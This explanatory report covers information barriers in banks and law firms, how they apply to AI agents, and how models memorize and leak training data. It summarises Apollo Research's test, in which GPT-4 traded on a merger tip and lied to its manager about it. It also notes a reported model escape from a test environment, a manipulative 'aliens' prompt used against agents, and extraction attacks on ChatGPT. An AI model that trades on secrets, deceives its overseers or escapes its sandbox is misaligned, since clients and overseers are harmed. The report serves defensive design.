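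At Mizuho, a Japanese bank's US broker, one desk handled companies' share buybacks. The buyback programmes were public, but the purchase dates and the orders' size and price limits were not. The desk entered these details into a system that a second desk could read, and traders there told other customers about them. The second desk hardly needed the data because it had almost no part in the buybacks. The SEC fined Mizuho $1.25 million in 2018.

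Some firms had written surveillance procedures but did not carry them out. The SEC fined Morgan Stanley $10 million in June 2006 for failing to maintain and enforce adequate procedures, including the monitoring of employees' trading accounts. Gore cites the case as an example of a bank being fined for lapses that could have led to insider trading, even though it was not found guilty of insider trading.

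A compliance officer at Wells Fargo Advisors had evidence of insider trading and dismissed it. In 2010, a broker at the firm learned from a customer that a private equity firm planned to buy Burger King. The broker bought shares, made $175,000 and tipped others. A barrier inside the firm probably could not have stopped this, because the information came from a customer. But the firm also ran look-back reviews, in which compliance staff check who traded just before market-moving news.

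The review found that the broker and some customers had bought within ten days of the announcement. Their purchases were the four largest positions in the security at the firm. According to a legal briefing republished by Mondaq, the officer decided these were not red flags and closed the file with no findings. Two other units also had warning signs, but none of the three told the others. The department was also months behind on at least 40 reviews of suspicious trading.

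In 2014 the SEC fined Wells Fargo Advisors $5 million in its first case charging a broker with failing to guard adequately against insider trading by the broker's own employees. Because the firm kept no proper record of reviews that ended without findings, it had little evidence that its other reviews had been adequate.

### How firms catch what gets through

Barrack and colleagues describe three lines of defence. The first is the bankers and traders, who must recognise a secret when they receive one. The second is a compliance team called the control room, which collects reports of secrets from across the firm and keeps the watch and restricted lists. The third is legal, compliance and risk staff.

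In a typical takeover, the deal team tells the control room that it is working for a client. The control room decides whether the information is material. If it is, the companies go on the watch list, or on the restricted list if trading has to stop.

The lists depend on timely reports from deal teams. Pinedo notes that these teams sometimes told the control room late, and that some firms waited for an official mandate from the client before listing a company. By then the bankers might have known about the deal for weeks. Other firms took a company off the list when the deal became public, although their bankers were still working on it and could still learn secrets. Examiners preferred systems that notify the control room automatically.

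When a trade looks suspicious, a log of who opened the deal files may show whether the trader knew about the deal. This requires each person to have a separate login, so Virtu's shared passwords undermined detection as well as access control.

In trade surveillance, firms look for patterns that a single trade would not reveal. Proskauer lists several: an account that trades in more than one company on the watch list, an account that has never traded a security before, a newly opened account, or a position that makes up a large part of an account. Firms had also begun to check instruments other than shares, since someone who knows of a takeover can profit from options, a fund that holds the target, or contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. When a reviewer clears a trade, the file should explain why. Examiners did not accept a note saying only that someone had looked at the trade.

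A firm's internal surveillance can miss trades made elsewhere. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses investment banker of feeding $41M healthcare insider trading ring* describes a banker who allegedly took deal information from internal messages and online data rooms. Friends allegedly traded on it through other brokers and British spread-betting firms, which take bets on share prices. The bank's own trading records would not have shown those trades, although its access logs might have shown the banker opening files.

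Some investment firms avoid the problem by having no barrier. Cairn Capital, a London fund manager with about 30 people in one open-plan room, decided company by company whether to receive private information. Once it received any, nobody at the firm could trade that company's securities. Oak Hill, an American firm, had the same rule: "if anyone receives any non-public information, we just restrict everyone." Gore reports that Cairn sometimes turned down business as a result. The rule still depends on people admitting what they know, but firms that use it don't need to control who talks to whom.

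Personal liability is meant to discourage people from breaching barriers. The best evidence that it does comes from Betzer, Gider and Limbach's *Do Financial Advisors Matter for M&A Pre-Announcement Returns?* (2022). They measured how much the target's share price rose in the ten trading days before 5,316 US takeover announcements from 1990 to 2014. Such a rise can be a sign that the news leaked, but it can also occur because investors guess that a bid is coming. After the SEC brought an insider trading case against senior staff at an advisory bank, the rises before that bank's later deals shrank by about a third of a standard deviation. Cases against junior staff had no significant effect. Betzer and colleagues suggest that a case against a junior employee does less harm to the bank's reputation and frightens fewer colleagues.

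### How much insider trading goes unprosecuted

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, tried to estimate the cases that nobody prosecutes. They collected 453 prosecuted US cases in which people had traded ahead of takeovers or quarterly earnings announcements between 1996 and 2016. Prosecutions on their own reveal only the product of two probabilities:

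share of announcements with a prosecuted case = V × D

V is the probability that someone trades illegally before an announcement. D is the probability that the authorities detect and prosecute that trading. If their product is 2.7%, V could be 27% and D 10%, or V could be 5.4% and D 50%.

To separate the two, Patel and Putniņš estimated both at once, using facts that should affect only one of them. The number of advisers on a takeover, for example, affects how many people could leak it. The regulators' budget affects the chance of being caught, and a would-be insider is unlikely to follow it closely. They reached these estimates:

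| Announcement | Preceded by insider trading (V) | Detected and prosecuted (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 19.8% (95% interval 16.2–22.8%) | 13.8% (12.0–15.8%) |
| Quarterly earnings | 5.1% (3.1–8.9%) | 14.3% (11.1–16.6%) |

A detection rate of 14% implies about seven violations for every one prosecuted, although the paper's summary says only that there are at least four times as many violations as prosecutions. The estimate depends on choosing facts that affect either the chance of insider trading or the chance of detecting it, but not both. The model assumes that unusual trading volume before an announcement attracts investigators but does not indicate whether insiders were trading. That assumption is questionable because insider trading itself adds to volume. The paper reports that its results held up with other sets of facts.

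Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *Informed options trading prior to takeover announcements*, avoided this problem by examining the trading directly. They found unusually heavy trading in options on the target's shares before about 25% of 1,859 US takeovers between 1996 and 2012, especially in options that pay off only if the price soon rises. They concluded that innocent causes such as rumours or good guesses were unlikely to explain more than half of this activity. The SEC brought cases over about 8% of all 1,859 takeovers. This isn't a detection rate, because the total includes takeovers with nothing suspicious about them. When the SEC did act, it took a little over two years on average, according to an article in The Conversation about an earlier version of the research.

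Neither study measures how often banks' barriers fail. News of a takeover can leak from the companies themselves, their lawyers or a printer, and a secret can cross a barrier without anyone trading on it.

The number of enforcement cases is an even poorer guide to leakage, because it depends on how hard regulators look. Suppose insiders trade before 200 of 1,000 takeovers and regulators catch 10% of these violations, bringing 20 cases. If a crackdown reduces violations to 150 and raises the detection rate to 20%, regulators will bring 30 cases, an increase of half even though violations fell by a quarter. Something like this may have happened after 2010, when the SEC began paying people who report violations. Patel and Putniņš estimate that detection became more likely over the period they studied and that insider trading became less common after the programme began.

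Prosecuted cases also tend to be the conspicuous ones, because unusual price movements attract investigators. The number of Section 15(g) cases isn't a count of leaks either, since the Virtu case involved no proven leak and one involving Mizuho covered many days of them. Measuring a leakage rate would require knowing how many secrets a firm held and checking what happened to each.

### What carries over to agents

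A person deciding whether to trade on a secret could lose a job, savings and possibly their liberty, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. The operator can stop an agent by shutting it down, but there is little reason to count on the threat of shutdown to deter it.

The people responsible can still be held liable. Section 15(g) covers misuse by the broker as well as by its staff, so a broker would probably be liable if its agent traded on a secret. The findings of Betzer and colleagues suggest that holding senior managers responsible would do more than blaming whoever typed the agent's instructions.

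Detection carries over to AI agents better than punishment does. Examiners could not trace what bankers said to traders in a corridor, but an operator can record every file an agent opens, every message it sends and every order it places. This works only if each agent has its own credentials and no unrecorded way to communicate, and if someone acts on the records. The Wells Fargo reviewer closed the review despite clear warning signs, and a bank running thousands of agents could generate far more alerts than its staff can read.

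Blocking the trade is safer. A bank can build a restricted list into its trading tool, so that the tool rejects any order from an agent whose context has contained the deal file. This applies Oak Hill's rule to a single run, and it is much less of a burden than with people, who cannot forget a takeover they have learned of. The bank can end the run and give the next job to an agent that never saw the file, as long as no notes carry over. Blocking also matters more for agents, because one that misuses information could repeat the mistake many times in the two years an investigation might take.

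In 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tested whether an agent would obey a rule against insider trading when no such block was in place. It had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a struggling company, while managers and colleagues sent messages pressing for better results. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but when it received a tip about an unannounced merger, it bought the shares in most runs. It consistently hid the real reason when it reported the trade to its manager, and it usually kept up the lie when asked directly.

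The researchers also varied the stated risk of being caught. GPT-4 traded on the tip less often when the risk was higher, which resembles deterrence, but once it had traded, a higher risk did not make it more honest. Explicit instructions against insider trading reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. The scenario was artificial and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result shows that an agent can behave this way, but not how often current agents would.

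Apollo Research used the scenario again in 2025 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which also concealed insider trading. This time the researchers tested whether a detector could recognise deception from the model's internal activity. Across several kinds of test, it caught at least 95% of deceptive answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

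The manager in the original simulation had only the agent's account of the trade. A log kept outside the agent's control would have recorded the tip entering the agent's context and the order going out soon afterwards, whatever the agent wrote in its report.

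## Deciding what an agent may read and remember

In Apollo Research's simulation, GPT-4 could trade on a tip about a merger because a message had put the tip in its context. Controlling what enters an agent's context leaves less misuse for later checks to catch, but it doesn't affect what the model memorized in training.

A firm building this part of a barrier has to answer four questions, in this order:

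1. Which information is secret? The list should include anything made from the secret, such as summaries, drafts and meeting notes, as well as the original files.
2. Which clients compete? Each group of competing clients forms a conflict class, and nobody may hold the secrets of two clients in the same class.
3. Whose permissions does the agent carry? It can have its own, or it can borrow those of the person who gave it the job.
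4. What does this run need? An agent that summarises one contract needs that contract and perhaps a template. It doesn't need the rest of the folder.

Mistakes in the first two answers carry over into the others.

### The Brewer–Nash rules

In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned the idea of conflict classes into rules that a computer can enforce. Their model labels every confidential file with a company and with that company's conflict class. The system also records which files each user has opened. A user who has opened nothing may start with any client. After that, two rules apply:

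- The read rule lets a user open a file if the user has already opened files about the same company, or has opened none about any company in that conflict class.
- The write rule lets a user write to a company's file only if the read rule allows access to it and the user has not read confidential files about any other company.

In symbols, let x be a file's conflict class and y its company. A user may open file r only if, for every file c that the user has already opened,

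x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r)

The user may write to file b only if y(a) = y(b) for every confidential file a that the user has opened.

The write rule matters when two agents share a file. Suppose a firm serves two competitors, Oil A and Oil B, and also Bank C, which competes with neither. Oil A secretly plans to bid for a gas field and will need a loan.

| Step | Action | Result under the rules |
|---|---|---|
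| 1 | Agent 1 reads Oil A's bidding plan | Allowed, because it has opened nothing else |
| 2 | Agent 1 reads Bank C's file | Allowed, because banks are a different conflict class |
| 3 | Agent 1 adds a note about Oil A's bid to Bank C's file | Refused by the write rule, because it has read Oil A's plan |
| 4 | Agent 2, which works for Oil B, reads Bank C's file | Allowed, because banks are a different conflict class |

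Without the write rule, step 3 would go ahead, and at step 4 Agent 2 would learn of Oil A's bid while working for Oil B. The read rule can't prevent this, because neither agent ever opens the files of two oil companies. Agent 1 need not be malicious to write the note, since an agent built to be helpful might well write it for Bank C's team, who would find it useful. Brewer and Nash proved that, with both rules in force, confidential information never leaves its own company's files.

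As an exception, Brewer and Nash let everyone read a company's figures once the firm has disguised them so that nobody can tell whose they are. They assumed that such a disguise was possible and set aside the problem of people working out the source. If the firm has only two oil clients, the disguise is useless, since anyone who works for Oil B and sees figures from "another oil company" knows whose they are.

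### Resetting and copying agents

In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) objected that the write rule makes ordinary work impossible, because a consultant who has read files about two clients cannot write anything into the system, even if the clients don't compete. Sandhu proposed applying the write rule to each running program instead of to the person. A consultant may then work for both an oil company and a bank, but any one program can read and write the files of only one of them. Sandhu also thought the rule useless against a dishonest consultant, who can telephone a rival, but it can stop a program with hidden code from copying files without its user's knowledge.

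A run of an agent can take the place of Sandhu's program. In the example, the firm would end Agent 1's run after its work for Oil A and start a new run for Bank C. The new run has never read Oil A's plan, so it has no secret to put in the bank's file, and the write rule lets it update that file.

A firm can't make its analysts forget what they have read, so it has to employ enough of them to keep rival clients apart. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. Even that may be too few, because if five analysts each serve a different car maker and all five also choose to work on Oil A, none of them can serve Oil B. Agents are easy to copy, so a firm that uses them need not run short.

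A firm can still run short of people to read its agents' work. An analyst who uses one clean agent for Oil A and another for Oil B learns both companies' secrets from the agents' answers. Brewer and Nash warned that the read rule must apply to the human user, who could otherwise open rival companies' files through two different programs. The firm therefore needs a record of what each run has read, to determine where that run may write. It also needs a record of what each person has learned, including through agents, to determine which clients that person may serve.

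Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, proposed permitting more writing by adding new walls as information moves. In the example, Agent 1 could write its note, but the system would then close Bank C's file to anyone working for Oil B. That keeps Oil A's secret safe, but fewer and fewer people can open the bank file. Tracking a label on each piece of data is a finer version of the same idea, and it belongs with controls on what an agent sends out.

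### What survives a reset

Ending a run clears only the agent's context. Information also remains in the search indexes that many agents use to find documents, because an index stores extracts of them. If a firm builds one index from all its clients' files and checks permissions only when someone opens an original, an agent working for Oil B could receive a passage from Oil A's plan as a search result. A weekly digest of the firm's deals would reveal even more, because every agent that reads it learns something about every client.

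Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent can keep a stored result after losing access to its source. For example, the agent may still have an answer drawn from a file it no longer has permission to open.

The safest rule is that a copy inherits the restrictions on everything that went into it. No run could then read a summary of files from both Oil A and Oil B, because no run may read both companies' files. *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance for financial firms from the open-source software foundation FINOS, recommends separate databases, caches, temporary files and credentials for each type of agent. Competing clients also need separate stores, because two runs of the same research agent can serve Oil A and Oil B.

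Deleting an assistant's saved memories may not remove the information in them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. They opened accounts for two invented people and mentioned personal details in conversations, choosing unusual values so that a correct answer later would point to memory rather than a guess. They then deleted all saved memories and chat histories and asked about the details. The average leakage rate after deletion was 2.1% for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT.

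Users could not rely on the list of saved memories that some of these products display. After ordinary conversations, the assistants revealed more details when asked about each one directly than the list contained, by an average of 21 percentage points. The gap was zero for Claude and 35 points for Copilot. The assistants also saved things nobody meant them to save. When the researchers pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored about another quarter of the 83 details they tracked. A forwarded client email containing such a phrase could have the same effect.

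Jarin and colleagues leave paid versions to later work, so these rates may not apply to products sold to businesses. A bank that runs its own memory store is in a better position than these users because it can delete the records itself and check that they are gone.

### How much agents overshare

Limits on what agents may read would matter less if agents reliably withheld unneeded information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 936 invented office tasks involving email, documents, calendars and other applications. An agent could complete every task without disclosing anything protected. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate for the hiring manager. GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background check while gathering material and included it in the update.

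The researchers tested 12 agents, each a pairing of a model with the software that runs it. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software leaked most, in 94.4%. All 12 completed more than 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate is little evidence that an agent keeps information private. When the researchers ran every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, which makes a single run without a leak weak evidence that an agent won't leak later.

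These rates are higher than a firm should expect in everyday use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and wrote instructions likely to encourage oversharing, such as a request for a self-contained briefing. They also didn't show the agents the privacy rules. The differences between the rates are more useful than the rates themselves. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in different software, OpenClaw, so a firm can't judge an agent by its model alone. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details but 84.7% of the personal preferences. News of a takeover usually appears in ordinary business prose, which probably makes it harder for an agent to recognise as secret than a card number.

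Saved memory adds to the problem because the same facts come up in task after task. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each, and put all of a person's facts in the model's context for every task. A person's high blood pressure, for example, belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. The researchers measured the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong.

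For GPT-5, that share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when GPT-5 did each task five times, because the model leaked different facts on different attempts. Across eight models, the five-attempt figure ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B.

Small risks add up quickly under repetition. If each run reveals a given fact with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in n runs is

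1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, a fact has a 55% chance of getting out within 40 runs.

The CIMemories figures depend on GPT-5's judgment of which facts belonged in which task, although the researchers kept only the clear-cut cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the facts make sense only alongside others, and that the released data lack many of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

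Training can change these rates in either direction. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained to share facts only where they belong had leaked fewer than 5% of them after 48 CIMemories tasks, while the untrained version had leaked about 26%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless-looking training for helpfulness can have the opposite effect. A model trained this way might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A model update could therefore raise a firm's leakage rate even if no permissions changed.

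### Four designs

Four common arrangements differ mainly in how much they leave to the agent's discretion:

| Design | What the agent can read | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | Every client's files | Any user's question can bring out any client's secret |
| The user's own permissions | Whatever the user may open | The agent can tell others what only the user may know |
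| One agent per client | One client's files | A person may use agents for two rivals |
| A filter in front of the agent | Only what the filter passes for this task | The filter can choose wrongly |

Shen's trader, who asked about trading volume and learned of a takeover, was using an agent of the first kind, which is protected only by an instruction to be discreet. The measurements of oversharing give little reason to trust such an instruction.

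The second design would have protected the bank from that trader, because the trader couldn't open the deal files. It is also convenient, since the firm already has lists of who may open which files. But it fails when a banker's agent writes to the trader. As Zhou and Zhang stress, permission to read a document does not include permission to send it. The design also gives every run far more access than it needs, because a senior banker may have access to dozens of deals.

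Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to limit the access a run inherits. A firm can wait to grant permissions until the agent has proposed a plan, because two plans for the same job may need different access. For example, an agent that uses the firm's own computers to prepare a report discloses nothing, while one that uses an outside service has to send it the records. Some systems use credentials that can't gain permissions when one agent passes work to another, so a helper can't end up with more access than the agent that called it. Others keep passwords with an intermediary, which makes approved requests on the agent's behalf. A document can inform an agent's decisions but should never grant it permission, so an email telling the agent to copy in the trading desk doesn't authorise it to do so.

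Using a separate agent for each client puts Sandhu's rule into practice. This works best when combined with the user's permissions, so that the agent gets a file only if it concerns the right client and the person who started the run may open it. Someone still has to record which people use which agents, and each client needs its own index and memory.

The fourth design, *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), is meant to protect against outsiders who manipulate an agent into revealing its user's data. An agent booking a restaurant table has good reason to share the user's phone number but not their medical history. In the paper's attack, the restaurant's side claims that aliens have invaded and that the agent must answer every question to save the Earth.

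AirGapAgent splits the work between two models. The user first states the task. A filter model reads the task and all the user's data, and picks out the fields that the task needs. A second model then talks to the outsider with only those fields in its context. If M is the filter, the second model works from

the outsider's question, the task, and M(task, data)

The filter M does not take the outsider's question as input, so no wording of the question can make it release more. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for something else, the agent must ask the user for approval.

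With Gemini Ultra as the agent, an ordinary design protected 94% of private data from straightforward questions but only 45% from a manipulative one. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. The tests used 20 invented people with 26 well-defined fields each, such as age and allergies, and the attacker could ask only one question. Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is not formally guaranteed to choose the right fields.

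Deal files would be harder to filter, because a client's lowest acceptable price may sit in the middle of a paragraph that the agent needs for other reasons, and the filter would have to rewrite that paragraph. The filter also has access to everything, like the senior executives above a bank's wall, so it should keep no memory and have no tools. The guarantee about wording depends on outsiders being unable to write to the user's data, which isn't true of an email inbox, where anyone can send instructions that the filter will read.

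A bank could sensibly use a separate run for each client and limit the agent's access to what the user is permitted to see. A filter is worth adding where the agent deals with outsiders and the data come in well-defined fields.

### Law firms and banks

Law firms call their information barriers ethical walls. A firm needs one when, for example, it hires a partner who learned the secrets of a client's opponent at another firm. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to protect clients' confidences. They also extend one lawyer's conflicts of interest to the whole firm, with some exceptions where the firm has an adequate wall. A court can disqualify a firm from a case if its wall fails.

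Pereyra (2026), in *Agents and Ethical Walls*, argues that agents make ethical walls harder to maintain because the walls control which people may open which folders. An agent asked to review one contract might retrieve 50 documents, and a supervising lawyer sees only the finished work. Pereyra recommends that firms confine each agent to one matter (a single case or deal) and import the walls from the conflict-checking systems they already use. An agent that can't confirm that a document belongs to the matter should skip it and report the doubt. The firm should also log every retrieval, since a court may ask for proof that the wall worked.

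The article appeared on the website of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Harvey says that its product enforces walls on retrieval, context and output, but offers no test results for that claim. The advice to confine agents to one matter is more credible, because it follows from reasoning that Sandhu, who had nothing to sell to law firms, published in 1992.

Some US banks have recently tightened control of their own agents, mostly out of concern that models could escape safeguards. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes their reaction after an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to unnamed banking and industry sources, several large and mid-sized banks now restrict the credentials agents receive and the systems they can access.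 The banks also keep passwords and records out of agents' reach, limit how long agents can work, and isolate test systems from live ones.

These measures reduce what a runaway agent could steal or break. They would not necessarily keep one client's secrets from another, because an agent with narrow credentials can still serve two rival clients within the system it is allowed to use. The sources mention no separation by client, and Reuters had no figures on whether the controls work. European banks can't rely on the EU's AI Act to resolve this either, since Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that it does not adequately deal with agents that carry personal data between private and professional settings.

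### What the limits cost

Telling an agent to be careful is the easiest control to apply, but it makes the agent less useful. When Fu and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of office tasks with a leak fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed information that reached the recipient also fell, from 93% to 81%. A more detailed instruction, to consider who was writing to whom and whether each item was appropriate, did slightly better overall. The recipient got 85% of the needed information, and 22.1% of tasks had a leak.

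Pressure from users made the agent leak more and deliver less of what the recipient needed. Telling the agent to be thorough increased leaks, and when a user listed relevant sources without checking them for secrets, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled.

Limits on access have different drawbacks. An agent confined to Oil A can't use what the firm learned about drilling costs from Oil B, even where sharing it would have been harmless. An agent that skips every doubtful document will sometimes miss one that matters. FINOS warns that separate stores and credentials can slow agents down and take more work to maintain, but gives no figures. AirGapAgent's filter reduced usefulness only slightly in tests, but the tasks were simple. In a complicated deal, the agent would probably have to ask for more information often, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

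Giving an agent less to read can also improve its work. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 tasks with between one and 12 needed items and an equal number of sensitive ones. As the number grew, GPT-5 leaked sensitive information in more tasks and passed on a smaller share of the needed information. Both kinds of item increased together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing sensitive ones. A firm can test whether restricting access helps by giving an agent the same tasks with the full folder and with only the files each task needs, then counting leaks and omissions.

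## Keeping information out of a model's weights

Suppose a bank trains a model on its old deal files to write better proposals for new clients. The bank then gives a trader an agent that runs on this model, with an empty context, no saved memory and no access to the merger team's folders. Under the Brewer–Nash rules, this agent would count as having opened no files, so it would be allowed to start work for any client. But the model's weights were trained on the deal files, so the agent may be able to repeat parts of those files.

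Access rules depend on file labels, and the weights have none. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Each document changes many of the same weights as other documents. No part of the finished model corresponds to a single client, so the bank can't withhold a client's information from the trader by blocking access to part of the model. It has to keep the information out of the training data or try to remove it from the model afterwards.

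### Trading agents that already know the prices

Financial firms run into this problem when they backtest a trading strategy, or test it on past data. A backtest needs a barrier in time, because an agent making decisions for June 2021 must not know how share prices moved in July. The tester can easily limit the agent's context to earlier news and prices. But if the model's training data ran to 2023, its weights may hold the later prices.

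*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 shares from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market rose by nearly the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but the agents' total returns were 50–72% lower in the later one.

Two periods are weak evidence, since a strategy can do worse for many reasons even in an equally strong market. Other experiments in the paper make memory a more likely explanation. The researchers wrote 2,000 questions about market events between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a certain day. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 scored between 85% and 93% on average, depending on the type of question. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators in the agents' context,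 69–82% of the predictions stayed the same. Some alterations may have been too small to justify a different prediction, but an agent that relied on its inputs should probably have changed its predictions more often.

In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) describe a system of 44 agents that decides how an institution should divide its money among types of asset. They concede that such a system cannot be completely backtested, because the models' training data include market history. The concession is more credible because all three founded or run companies in this business and would have gained from a flattering backtest. They say they reduce the problem with proprietary techniques, which outsiders cannot assess.

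The dependable test is to run the agent on dates after its training cutoff, but the firm may have to wait months for enough of those dates to pass. Li and colleagues propose having the model write a trading rule as computer code, which then makes the trades. The code doesn't store past prices, but the model can still use hindsight when writing it. A model trained on articles about the 2023 boom in AI shares might write a rule that favours chipmakers.

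### How researchers test for memorization

A model has memorized training text if it stores the text in its weights and can later reproduce it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which is getting the model to output the text. If a tester extracts a long passage, the model must have memorized it, but after a failed attempt the passage may still be in the weights, and a different prompt might extract it.

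*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorized some of its training text. The prevailing view at the time was that large models memorized little, because developers trained them on huge collections of text and went through each only a few times. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out passages that it rated as unusually probable compared with a reference such as another model. Of 1,800 such passages, more than 600 were exact copies of training text. One gave a person's name, address and phone number, and some appeared in only one training document.

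GPT-2's prediction error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, so average figures did not show that it had memorized passages. Memorized text also sometimes appeared without an attack. Carlini and colleagues found a memorized passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3. Training ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant did not remove what it had memorized. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a way to make it drop its chatbot style and output training data at 150 times the usual rate.

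*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard extraction test. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, long enough that a chance match is very unlikely. The prompt must not reveal the answer. As Cooper points out, a chatbot given the first line of a Harry Potter book and told to repeat it will do so whether or not it has memorized the line.

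This test suits books better than deal secrets. "Oil A will bid $40 a share in March" is far shorter than 50 tokens, but it contains everything a trader needs. To show that a model memorized such a short fact, a tester needs a negative control, such as asking the same questions of a model that never trained on the deal files. Planting unique strings, known as canaries, in the training data makes the comparison easier.

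A membership test checks whether a given document was in the training data. It reveals less than extraction, because the tester must already have the document. In the strongest versions, the tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles when it processes that document. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random document from the training data above a random document from outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

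Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters, to test whether a given document was in a model's training data. Under typical training conditions, the test never reached an AUC of 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found no correlation between how easily the test identified a document and how easily they could extract it from the model. A firm that uses only membership tests or only extraction tests can therefore miss memorization that the other would detect.

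### How much the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization by compression. If a model has stored a document, someone who has the model can encode that document in fewer bits. Some of the saving comes from general knowledge, such as how English sentences usually continue, so they subtract it by using a reference model that has this knowledge:

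memorization = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the reference and trained models together

To find the maximum, they trained small models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so any saving had to come from memorization. As they added data, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8.

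Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate, measured using invented facts, of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method in a different setup and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Even with compression, the model could have memorized only a small part of that text. Morris and colleagues predict that membership tests will be unreliable on the average document for most modern models.

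A bank worried about one particular memo cannot rely on the average. An uncompressed memo of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits, which about 6,700 of the model's 8 billion parameters can hold. The model has ample room for it, so whether it memorizes the memo depends on how the developers trained it.

### What makes a model memorize more

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text appeared more often in training, and when the prompt contains more of the text that came before it. Each relationship was log-linear, so every tenfold increase in model size, repetition or prompt length added roughly the same amount. A longer prompt brings out more of what the model has already stored, so testing with only short prompts will underestimate memorization.

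How well a model memorizes a text depends partly on how often the text appears relative to the rest of the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, biographies and test questions in training data, each between 0 and 256 times, and trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models trained on less data memorized the planted text better, even when it appeared the same number of times. Models could also forget text that appeared early in training and never again. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive data in a larger training set and to place it early in training.

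Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of data. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its deal files, the sensitive text comes last and makes up much of that data. The bank may also train on the files several times. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC of their membership test rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

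Banks often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 2 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the true capacity may be higher. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes, roughly the plain text of four or five novels.

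Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce training data that it had stopped reproducing. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on names and email addresses from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public, and then on unrelated text until the models gave fewer of the addresses correctly. They then simulated an attacker who has the later model but none of the true addresses. The attacker has the model generate addresses, keeps those to which it assigns the highest probability, and fine-tunes it on them. Across six models, this raised the share of target addresses the attacker recovered by 6–21 percentage points.

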